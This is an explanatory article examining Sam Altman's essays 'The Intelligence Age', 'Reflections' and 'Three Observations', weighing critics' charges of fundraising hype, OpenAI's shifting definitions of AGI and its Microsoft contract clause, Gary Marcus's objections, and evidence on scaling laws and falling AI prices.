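# Sam Altman's essays "The Intelligence Age", "Reflections" and "Three Observations" and their critics

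## "The Intelligence Age" and the charge of fundraising hype, September 2024

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He published three essays online about the future of artificial intelligence: "The Intelligence Age" on 23 September 2024, "Reflections" on 5 January 2025 and "Three Observations" on 9 February 2025. In them he predicted machines far more capable than people, possibly within a decade or so, and prosperity beyond anything in history. Readers paid attention because Altman ran the company that had set off the AI boom, but many distrusted the essays because that company depended on investors' money.

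OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Altman recalled in *Reflections* (2025) that its founders expected only to do research and did not foresee having to build products or needing "such a crazy amount of capital". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later its board dismissed Altman without warning, but he returned within days. By October 2024, more than 250 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to Fortune (2024), which also cited New York Times figures of $300 million in revenue for August 2024 and a projected $11.6 billion for 2025. Costs far exceeded income, and Karpf (2024), in *It’s Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* in The Atlantic, put the company's reported spending at $7 billion a year.

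A few terms recur in all three essays. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI defines it, according to TIME, as a highly autonomous system "that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Compute is the computing power used for training, which builds a model from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to get answers. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction.

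### The argument of the essay

In *The Intelligence Age*, Altman (2024) begins by arguing that people can do more than their grandparents could because they inherit what society has built, not because their genes have changed. He sees AI as the next addition to that inheritance. He imagines a team of virtual experts for every adult and a patient tutor for every child, in any subject and any language.

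Altman attributes AI's progress to deep learning, which worked, "got predictably better with scale", and received more and more resources from its developers. Deep learning programs learn from examples. They consist of many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units until the outputs fit the data. Altman writes that humanity has found an algorithm that can learn any distribution of data, which means roughly the pattern behind any body of text, pictures or measurements. He adds that the more compute and data the algorithm gets, the better it becomes at helping people solve hard problems.

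From there he extrapolates that AI will keep improving with scale and that its developers will sort out the remaining details. He predicts that assistants will soon act on people's behalf, for instance by coordinating their medical care, and that AI systems will later help design their own successors and speed up all of science. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)," Altman writes. He expects achievements such as repairing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics to become commonplace eventually, given abundant intelligence to produce ideas and abundant energy to carry them out.

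All of this depends on building enough data centres, chip factories and power stations. Altman warns that without them AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over", used mostly by the rich. The reasoning is ordinary economics. Scarce goods go to those who can pay for them or take them by force, so anyone who wants AI for everybody should want compute to be cheap and plentiful. Altman grants elsewhere that the story will not be entirely positive and that labour markets will change, though he thinks most jobs will change slowly and notes that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. But war over scarce compute is the only specific disaster he describes, and his remedy is to build more infrastructure.

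The weak step in Altman's argument is from past progress to the forecast. Models had improved with scale by 2024; even The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter somewhat sceptical of the essay, called this objectively true. It does not follow that they will keep improving all the way to superintelligence. Altman assures readers that "we will solve the remaining problems" but does not list them. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) noted that a significant number of technical experts thought OpenAI's approach would not be enough by itself. Altman's phrase "a shocking degree of precision" describes how consistently performance rises with compute and data, not how accurate any one answer is. The Algorithmic Bridge misread it when it objected that people trick chatbots into silly errors for sport.

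### How long is "a few thousand days"?

Counting from 23 September 2024, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 in December 2032 and 5,000 in June 2038. By 6 December 2026, 804 days had passed, so the shortest period still had more than three years to run. Futurism interpreted "a few thousand days" as "an indeterminate number of years". The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *An AI Call to Arms*, took it to mean at least 3,000 days and allowed for anything under 10,000, which puts the latest date in February 2052.

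Taken literally, Altman's sentence sets no date by which it could be proved wrong. He says that superintelligence could arrive within the period, adds that "it may take longer", and is confident only that it will come eventually. Siegler observed that the hedge more or less cancels any firm date. Still, a forecaster who attaches a number and an exclamation mark means to convey more than bare possibility, and "a few thousand" ordinarily means something like three to five thousand. On that reading, the forecast would be wrong if superintelligence arrived before December 2032 or had not arrived by June 2038.

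Either verdict needs some test of what counts as superintelligence, and the essay gives none. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), an OpenAI post that Altman wrote with his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, had already come closer to one. It described AI systems that exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. That description is still loose, but an economist could at least begin to measure whether a system meets it.

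### The charge

Suspicion of Altman's forecasts predated the essay. On 17 September 2024, Fortune ran an extract from a book by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of OpenAI, under a headline that accused Altman, Elon Musk and the rest of the Silicon Valley elite of manipulating the public (Marcus (2024), in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate*). The essay appeared six days later. Some of the response was weary, as in BGR's *‘I am so freaking tired of all the AI hype’* (2024). TechSpot reported the "bold prediction" alongside the news that OpenAI was trying to raise $6 billion to $6.5 billion. In *ChatGPT's critique of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's vision of the AI future*, Trencseni (2024) reported that programmers argued about the essay at length on the forum Hacker News. He also had one of OpenAI's models write a critique of it.

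Axios wrote that a funding round of around $6 billion, at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI might become. Karpf argued more bluntly that OpenAI can raise billions while spending far more than it takes in because its primary product is stories, not technology. He cited "The Intelligence Age" as an example of such a story.

The figures support this argument. The October 2024 valuation of $157 billion was about 13 times the revenue OpenAI projected for 2025, by Fortune's reckoning, and about 44 times its annual revenue if every month had been like August 2024. Investors pay such a price only if they expect a far larger business later, and they base that expectation partly on the chief executive's forecasts. Altman's forecast has no firm date, so it cannot be proved wrong before the money arrives. It also leads to the conclusion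 that the world should spend heavily on the chips and power that OpenAI needs. The argument does not require Altman to be lying. The valuation was also not extreme for the time, since Fortune put the chip maker Nvidia at roughly 16 times projected revenue, though it put Google's parent company, Alphabet, at 5.3.

Marcus has gone further, asking whether Elizabeth Holmes had also kept "doubling down on bigger and bigger promises", according to Futurism. Holmes founded Theranos, a blood-testing company that collapsed after investigators found its leaders had deceived investors about what its technology could do. The comparison is a poor fit for "The Intelligence Age" because OpenAI had a working product with hundreds of millions of users, and if Altman oversold anything, it was what AI would do in the future.

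Siegler listed the funding round among the possible reasons for the timing but thought it more likely that Altman was addressing governments, which control land, permits and power supply, because the annual debate of the United Nations General Assembly was about to open. He considered the infrastructure passage the real substance of the essay. He also suspected that Altman was trying to coin a name for the era. The name has lasted at least inside OpenAI, where Ball (2026) launched a company blog under it in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. In *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, McKay rejected the talk of hubris and called the essay conviction, but reported that the business-school professor Ethan Mollick had called it a possibly premature victory lap.

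### The essays beside the funding rounds

"The Intelligence Age" came out while OpenAI was closing a funding round. Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, led the round, and Microsoft, Nvidia and SoftBank joined it, O'Brien (2024) reported for the Associated Press in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in fresh funding*. OpenAI's *New funding to scale the benefits of AI* (2024) confirmed the $6.6 billion total and a post-money valuation of $157 billion, which includes the new money. Earlier in 2024 the valuation had been $86 billion, according to Seamons (2024) in *OpenAI Sees Its Valuation Explode*.

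News of the next round broke at the end of January 2025. The Edge Malaysia's *OpenAI in talks to raise up to US$40b in new funding* (2025) gave a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. Reuters' *OpenAI in talks for investment round valuing it up to $340 billion* (2025) cited a higher figure from the Wall Street Journal. It added that some of SoftBank's money might pay for OpenAI's share of Stargate, a joint venture with Oracle and SoftBank that planned to invest up to $500 billion. OpenAI published the final terms in *New funding to build towards AGI* (2025). Fortune (2025), citing the research firm PitchBook, called the round the largest financing round of all time.

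| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | "The Intelligence Age" | Altman |
| 2 October 2024 | $6.6 billion raised at $157 billion post-money | OpenAI |
| 5 January 2025 | "Reflections" | Altman |
| 30 January 2025 | Press reports talks on up to $40 billion, at $260 billion pre-money or up to $340 billion overall | The Edge Malaysia; Reuters |
| 9 February 2025 | "Three Observations" | Altman |
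| 31 March 2025 | $40 billion announced at $300 billion post-money | OpenAI |

SoftBank agreed to provide the money for the last round in two stages, $10 billion in mid-April and $30 billion in December, and the second payment depended on OpenAI becoming a for-profit company by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to raise $40 billion in SoftBank-led round to boost AI efforts*.

### How well the charge holds up

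The essay's closeness to a funding round proves little, because OpenAI was so often raising money. The SoftBank round was announced 189 days after the first essay. On about 70 of those days the public already knew that a round was under way, and private talks must have begun before the press heard of them. An essay published on a random day in that period would have had a better than one-in-three chance of appearing during a raise. OpenAI continued to raise money after the SoftBank round. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Mulls Funding at $750 Billion Value, Information Says* (2025) reported new talks in December 2025, and by the end of March 2026 OpenAI (2026) had closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion.

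The charge fits some of the three essays much better than others. "Reflections" fits it worst, because it came 95 days after one funding round closed and 25 days before the first reports of the next, and because Altman thanks the journalist Josh Tyrangiel, who had interviewed him for Bloomberg, "for sort of prompting this". The best fit is "Three Observations", which appeared ten days after the reports of the SoftBank talks. In it, Altman concludes from his claims about the economics of AI that "we see no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop".

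The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge first described "The Intelligence Age" as "an investor pitch in the shape of a philosophical essay", but then doubted that description because OpenAI had more willing investors than it needed and was reportedly asking each of them for at least $250 million. That is a good reply for the September round, but a weaker one for the long run, since the next round was six times as large and also needed investors. Altman never names OpenAI or asks for money in the essay, but he does argue that the world should build much more of what OpenAI depends on.

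Altman had given a similar timeline sixteen months before "The Intelligence Age". In a May 2023 post, he and his co-founders called it conceivable that AI would pass expert level in most domains "within the next ten years". That period ends on 22 May 2033, 3,163 days after the essay, so the essay's "a few thousand days" restated the earlier forecast in a different unit. OpenAI already had Microsoft's money in 2023, so the earlier date does not clear Altman of commercial interest in general, but it does count against the idea that he produced a timeline to close a deal.

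The dispute over hype often conflates whether Altman was sincere, whether he benefited and whether he was right. The evidence leans towards his being sincere. He kept to roughly the same horizon for years, and he sometimes talked expectations down when a promoter might have kept quiet. On 20 January 2025, ten days before news of the SoftBank talks, he complained that "Twitter hype is out of control again" and denied rumours that OpenAI had already achieved AGI (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). In August 2025, with most of the SoftBank round still due, he said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI (Fortune, 2025). Neither remark did him much harm. The first dampened a rumour that OpenAI would soon have had to disappoint, and in the second he singled out tiny startups with "insane" valuations while insisting that AI was the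 most important thing to happen in a very long time. Some critics accept that he may be sincere but still object to the hype. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) likened many of his statements to "hustles" or "pitches" but allowed that he might believe them.

OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled between October 2024 and March 2025, but it is unknown whether the essays contributed. Investors in rounds of this size see accounts and products that the public does not, and the conditions they set concerned OpenAI's legal structure. A widely read essay by the chief executive probably had some effect on the general enthusiasm, but nobody has measured it.

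Altman's motive to exaggerate is a good reason to discount claims he asks readers to take on trust, though it doesn't show that they are false. His assurance about the remaining problems is one such claim, and Axios paraphrased his message to technical readers as "Trust me". He may have seen promising results inside OpenAI, but he had good reason to present them favorably. Researchers with no stake in OpenAI can, however, check his claim that AI improves predictably with scale against published results, and his fundraising has no bearing on whether that claim is true.

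## "Reflections" and the meaning of AGI, January 2025

In *Reflections*, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". How much he was claiming depends on what he meant by AGI, although the claim looks easier to test than his earlier "a few thousand days". OpenAI was using several definitions of AGI that winter, and billions of dollars depended on the one in its contract with Microsoft.

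### What the essay claims

Most of "Reflections" is memoir. Altman describes the launch of ChatGPT, the strain of building a company around it in two years, and growth from about 100 million weekly users to more than 300 million. He dwells on his dismissal in November 2023, which he learned of on a video call in a Las Vegas hotel room. He calls the episode "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included", and writes that nobody could get a satisfactory answer about the reasons. He leaves out the board's stated complaint, recounted by TIME, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for OpenAI, attributed it to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to worries about product safety.

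AGI and superintelligence take up three short paragraphs near the end. Altman writes that OpenAI knows how to build AGI, that the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025, and that the company is now turning its aim to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He does not say that OpenAI has built AGI. He gives no date and describes no method, except to say at the start that the company has moved on to models capable of complex reasoning. These models, of which OpenAI's o1 was the first, work through a problem at length before they answer. He was more specific in a Bloomberg interview at the time, saying that AGI would "probably get developed during [Trump's] term", which ends in January 2029. Some readers believed more than he had claimed, and later that month he had to deny rumours that Fortune (2025) traced to teasers from OpenAI employees.

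An engineer can know how to build a bridge before building it and can calculate in advance what it will carry, but AI developers learn much of what a model can do only after they have trained it. Altman's confidence was therefore a forecast that OpenAI's existing methods would be enough to build AGI, and outsiders could check it only by waiting.

The turn towards superintelligence was a change of aim. TIME noted that OpenAI had earlier stressed that its mission was to build AGI, not superintelligence. "With superintelligence, we can do anything else," Altman writes, and he sets no upper limit on how capable it should become. By 30 November 2026 he wanted such a limit, and in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* he and Brockman argue for "limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

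### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's wording about highly autonomous systems and "most economically valuable work" comes from its Charter of April 2018. This is the company's oldest definition of AGI and probably what Altman meant by "as we have traditionally understood it". To apply this demanding standard, an economist could list the tasks people are paid for, weight them by wages, and count the share that AI does better without help. The result would depend heavily on whether manual work counts. Fortune (2025) paraphrased the definition as doing most valuable "cognitive" tasks as well as a human or better, which leaves out manual work and requires AI only to match people. Outsiders could therefore check whether AGI in the Charter's sense exists, despite some disagreement over borderline cases, but in January 2025 they could not check whether OpenAI knew how to build it.

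Five weeks after "Reflections", *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025) called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a looser version: a "system that can tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". This version drops autonomy, economic value and the word "most". "Many fields" could mean ten or a thousand, and "increasingly complex" sets no threshold. A generous reader could have said that o1 already qualified, though Altman wrote only that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view. This definition is so easy to satisfy that, under it, saying in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI was not daring and conveyed very little. The leading models of 2026 meet it comfortably.

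In a footnote to the term AGI, Altman says he does not intend to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft. He calls the footnote silly and says he wrote it to head off journalists seeking clicks. He had a better reason, because The Information, a technology news site, had reported in December 2024 that a 2023 agreement between the companies contained a financial test of AGI. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the contract kept the Charter's idea of outperforming humans and added a requirement that OpenAI's systems be able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion.

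A profit test is harder to check than it sounds, because the reported wording concerns the "ability to generate" the money, which somebody has to forecast. TIME reported that the decision lay within the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. Profit is also a poor measure of intelligence. A machine that outperformed people at most work might earn little if rivals sold the same thing cheaply, while a much less capable one might earn a fortune from advertising. By this test, Altman's sentence would have meant that OpenAI, which did not expect an annual profit until 2029, knew how to build an extremely profitable product.

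Altman has shown little attachment to any of these definitions. He told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term", and in August 2025 he called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said that they would "define what that means" when the time came. That goal has a date, but OpenAI is unlikely to miss it if the company defines success after seeing the result.

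### The AGI clause

The vagueness of the term "AGI" had financial consequences because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the arrangement to July 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI could thus raise money for computing without selling the AGI it had been founded to create.

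By January 2025 Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, and a declaration of AGI would have ended its access to OpenAI's models and let OpenAI end some of their agreements. Only OpenAI could make that declaration, and Fortune reported that Microsoft worried it would come too early. The profit test gave Microsoft some protection, because OpenAI could hardly declare AGI until its systems looked able to pay the early investors in full. OpenAI also risked a serious conflict with Microsoft, its largest backer and exclusive cloud provider, if Microsoft disputed the declaration. OpenAI probably gained more from being able to threaten a declaration than it would have from making one.

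Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their contract when "Reflections" came out. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* reports that they were discussing Microsoft's equity stake, its exclusivity as cloud provider and its 20% share of revenue. Any sign that AGI was near helped OpenAI in those talks. There is no evidence that Altman wrote the sentence as a bargaining move, and knowing how to build AGI did not trigger any terms of the contract.

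Under the new agreement, announced on 28 October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft received rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so a declaration would no longer end its access. Once the panel confirmed AGI, Microsoft would still lose its exclusive rights and its share of revenue. It would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise run until 2030. Its one-fifth share of revenue could have been worth $20 billion in 2029 if OpenAI reached the $100 billion it hoped for. Microsoft also won the right to pursue AGI by itself, and it held about 27% of OpenAI, so it would recover part of any such loss as a shareholder.

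The panel would make the decision instead of OpenAI, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies had not specified its members, criteria or definition of AGI. On 27 February 2026, as OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, the two companies said in a joint statement (OpenAI, 2026) that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it remained the same.

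Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that removed the clause. OpenAI now pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that wording that the clause was dead. OpenAI gave up the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, in return for the cap and the right to sell its products through any cloud company. Microsoft gave up exclusive use of the technology for income that no panel could cut short. It keeps its licence through 2032 and has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

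Brockman confirmed as much on 3 September 2026, when he told reporters at the launch of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, countered that it had become a marketing term. The timing supports him to some extent. Before April, a declaration would have needed the panel's agreement and moved large sums of money, but by September OpenAI's president could speak of an AGI era without contractual consequences. Astra was also a much stronger model than anything OpenAI had in 2025, so the change in the contract may not fully explain his remark.

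### Gary Marcus's objections

Marcus answered "Reflections" within a day. In *Sam Altman thinks that AGI is basically a solved problem*, he listed weaknesses of large language models, the text-trained programs behind ChatGPT, and argued that nobody had a principled solution to any of them. His title goes somewhat further than Altman did. He added that he was not completely certain and would consider new evidence. Much of the list was familiar from an essay he wrote in March 2022. Marcus recalled in *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?* that the essay had argued that scale was not everything and that reaching AGI would take a new paradigm.

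Marcus's main objection was that models do well on problems resembling their training examples and poorly on others, a weakness that researchers call distribution shift. He cited a paper in which o1 did 30% worse on problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, when the researchers made small changes such as renaming the variables. Renaming a variable doesn't make a proof harder for somebody who understands it, so the drop suggests that o1 was partly relying on memory.

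That was good evidence about o1, but it is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and no training data contained a proof for Claude to recall. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quoted the organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a test made of unfamiliar environments, as reporting that Astra surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. Marcus called the model impressive and said the key question was how robust its abilities were.

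Kelly and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Humanity's First Exam*, which tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Random errors could account for much of that drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time would get five tries in a row right about 86% of the time if its errors were random. The drop is therefore not proof that rewording confuses the models, though the cause hardly matters to someone who needs a correct answer every time.

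Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had just reviewed the models' everyday common-sense reasoning, which Marcus called "dodgy". Kelly and colleagues' single-try scores are evidence against applying that description to the best models now. The evidence is stronger because they built their questions from ones that some model had already got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text.

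Language models hallucinate, stating falsehoods as fluently as facts. Marcus attributed this to their lack of the distinct, reliable records a database holds, a point he had first made in 2001. This objection has held up better than most of the others. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do not answer it, because Alpöge and Claude worked in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step and rejects any that is false. Legal briefs and news summaries have no such checker. Whether hallucination rules out AGI depends on how often a system is wrong and whether anyone catches the errors, since people misremember things too and employers still hire them.

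**Fragile benchmark results.** Marcus suspected that o1's best scores came from training on large numbers of generated examples, which developers can produce for mathematics but not for open-ended work. He added that some results were hard to replicate, and that OpenAI had presented its next model, o3, without a clean test on unfamiliar material. Scores still depend heavily on the test set-up. Astra got 63% on ARC-AGI-3 in one set-up and 99% in another that connected the model to the test with different software. This is a reason to read any single score with care, but no longer much reason to doubt the underlying ability, at least in mathematics, where AI has moved on from benchmarks to open problems.

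Marcus wrote that many leading figures thought "pure LLM scaling" was reaching diminishing returns, as he had anticipated in 2022. If he meant that progress would stall, he was wrong. Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run to date, and Marcus accepted reports that it was a genuine advance. If he meant only that larger models would not be enough, the evidence supports him, since developers added long reasoning and outside tools. He found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra writes out explicit symbolic models of its environments, which he had urged the field to pursue for nearly a decade. He also complained that little is known about how Astra works. Until OpenAI explains more, outsiders cannot tell whether its designers built in this modelling or whether it emerged from training, which would be closer to Altman's original bet.

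Reasoning models were very expensive to run, and Marcus doubted that OpenAI could ever offer o3 at a profit. Altman had admitted that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription. On 13 November 2026, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that prices had fallen, competition had grown and profits remained elusive, apart from one exceptional quarter at Anthropic. He conceded that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He then treated a fall in share prices as the bursting of the bubble and wrote that Anthropic would be lucky to be valued at $1.5 trillion. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* that the company ended its first day of trading six days later at roughly $1.75 trillion. A lack of profit doesn't show whether AGI is possible, because a brilliant machine could still lose money, but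 under the old contract with Microsoft it would have been a strong argument that OpenAI had not reached AGI.

### Marcus and Altman after January 2025

The quarrel became personal in June 2025, after Altman published another essay, "The Gentle Singularity", and Marcus compared him with Elizabeth Holmes. In *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*, Wilkins reports Altman's reply that he could not tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest". Altman also cited hundreds of millions of happy users and the fifth-biggest website in the world. This answered the hint of fraud but not the charge of exaggeration, because a popular product can still fall well short of what its maker promises next. Marcus responded more mildly than in his first post, saying that he would be "singing OpenAI's praises" if Altman and others had not so overstated the technology's current and near-term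 abilities.

Marcus has also made his doubts testable. At the end of 2024, he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, made a bet about ten tasks for AI. As far as Marcus knew, no AI had done any of the ten when Astra came out in September 2026.

In late November 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but maintained that AGI had still not arrived. He argued that AGI would not have needed a gifted mathematician to guide it, and he likened the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. Neither argument is strong. Hardly any human could prove the Riemann hypothesis, with or without guidance, so the first argument sets the bar for AGI far above human level. The comparison with Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue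 could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write software.

Marcus's argument about Lean is stronger. Hundreds of people or more spent years building Lean's library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics, and a model can use Lean and the library to check at once whether a step is valid. Medicine, business and robotics have nothing like them, so Marcus expects AI to advance more slowly there. This is a serious objection to any claim of AGI under the Charter's definition, because most economically valuable work has no automatic way to check the answer.

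## "Three Observations" on scaling, prices and value, February 2025

Five weeks after "Reflections", Altman turned from whether OpenAI could build AGI to what AI costs and is worth. *Three Observations* is mostly about how work and society will change, but its predictions depend on three short claims about economics. Altman writes that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that the value of steadily rising intelligence is "super-exponential", meaning it grows faster than any exponential function. Researchers have plenty of data on scaling and prices. Altman gives none on value, although his case for ever more investment depends on that claim.

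### Intelligence as a logarithm

The base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1, of 100 is 2 and of 1,000 is 3, so each tenfold increase in a number adds 1 to its logarithm. If Altman is right, a developer who raises spending from $10 million to $100 million must then raise it to $1 billion to get the same gain in intelligence again, and to $10 billion to get it a third time.

Altman bases this on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs to predict how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. The error is usually test loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text in passages it has not seen. In the laws OpenAI published in 2020, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of about −0.05, so the logarithm of the loss drops by the same amount with every tenfold increase in compute. Defining intelligence as minus the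 logarithm of the loss gives Altman's equation exactly, but that definition is a choice. Although models that predict text better also tend to solve more problems, the formula for loss doesn't predict which problems they will solve next.

Four weeks before Altman's essay, the philosopher Toby Ord described the same laws as "poor but predictable scaling" in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). With an exponent of 0.05, halving the loss means doubling the compute 20 times, a millionfold increase. Ord noted that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. Computer scientists normally regard a method as hopeless if it needs exponentially more resources for steady gains. Better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but Ord thinks they do not change the shape of the curve. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that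 the industry had halved the loss once, and that halving it again would take another millionfold increase in compute.

Altman and Ord agree on the mathematics, since a logarithmic relationship means diminishing returns. Altman's claim that "you can spend arbitrary amounts of money and get continuous and predictable gains" is true of the formula, but it leaves out how quickly the gain per dollar shrinks. "Arbitrary" also goes beyond the evidence, because researchers have checked the scaling laws only over the range of compute used so far. Ord noted that the later Chinchilla study found that loss falls even more slowly than the 2020 formula predicts.

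The evidence since then fits a logarithm fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines many test scores into an index of capability. The best score on it has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while training costs have multiplied by 3.5 each year. Altman's equation predicts this pattern of steady gains from exponentially growing costs. However, models without long reasoning gained only 6 points a year, so a change of method more than doubled the pace. The return on each tenfold increase in spending therefore depends partly on what researchers discover.

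Some of the progress also came from spending more each time a model runs. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, compared scores with the cost of running each test. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, roughly half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on running the models. The share was much smaller for competition mathematics and software engineering.

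Ord has since extended his argument to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. In OpenAI's chart for o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from around 20% to around 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from around 33% to around 66%. Ord concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Developers pay for training once but for inference at every use, so Ord expected running costs to remain a burden.

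Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but cautions that OpenAI left the numbers off the chart's horizontal axis and that better training methods can steepen the curve. It also argues that the burden fades as each level of ability gets cheaper, an argument that depends on Altman's claim about prices. Developers charge by the token, a chunk of text that is often part of a word. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, a score of about 27% took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million that December, at roughly a third of the cost.

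### The price of a given level of AI

Altman's example is the fall in price "from GPT-4 in early 2023 to GPT-4o in mid-2024", which he puts at about 150 times. That figure is wrong as written. GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, as *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* confirms. GPT-4o launched 14 months later at $5 and $15. The input price had fallen by a factor of 6 and the output price by a factor of 4, which is about 4.6 and 3.3 per year, well short of tenfold.

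The figure of 150 fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Its input was 200 times cheaper than GPT-4's and its output 100 times cheaper, which gives a midpoint of 150. The equivalent annual price declines are roughly 50-fold for input and 30-fold for output. Epoch AI's price table, which assumes three input tokens for each output token, is consistent with these figures. It lists GPT-4 at $37.50, GPT-4o at $7.50 and GPT-4o mini at $0.26.

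Altman probably just left out the word "mini", but the omission matters because his claim is about a *given* level of AI. GPT-4o mini did better than GPT-4 at hard mathematics and in blind comparisons by users, but it fell short of GPT-4's 86% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which became available at $0.18 four days before the essay, would have been a sounder example. It scored 88% on MMLU and was more than 200 times cheaper than GPT-4 had been just under two years earlier, which works out to a price drop of about 17 times a year.

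Studies of the general rate disagree widely, mainly because they price different things. Epoch AI's 2025 study tracked the token price of the cheapest model that reached a fixed score on each of six tests. It left out reasoning models, and Epoch AI has since called the result "unusually vulnerable" to developers tuning their models to the tests. Gundlach and colleagues priced a whole run of each test, so a model that needed more tokens for the same score counted as more expensive. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores in mathematics, science and games of skill.

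Two other studies by economists cover the whole price list. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) divides models into price tiers and estimates how long prices in each tier took to halve. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collects 21,024 list prices, estimates how price varied with capability each month, and calculates how the price of a constant level of capability changed.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Fall per year |
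|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score | Three years to early 2025 | 9 to 900 times; median 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A whole test run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5 to 10 times |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a fixed score | 2023 to 2026 | 13 times |
| Du | Tokens, by price tier | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9 times (economy); 1.6 times (mid-tier) |
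| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7 times |

Altman's tenfold rate is a good estimate for a customer who needs a fixed test score and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. List prices in general fall far more slowly. Zhu explains that a new model usually enters the market at about the price of the models it surpasses, so customers get more capability for similar money. The prices of models already on sale hardly change, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu also could not establish a fall in the price of a completed task, though the data on tasks were too limited to test Roodman's result.

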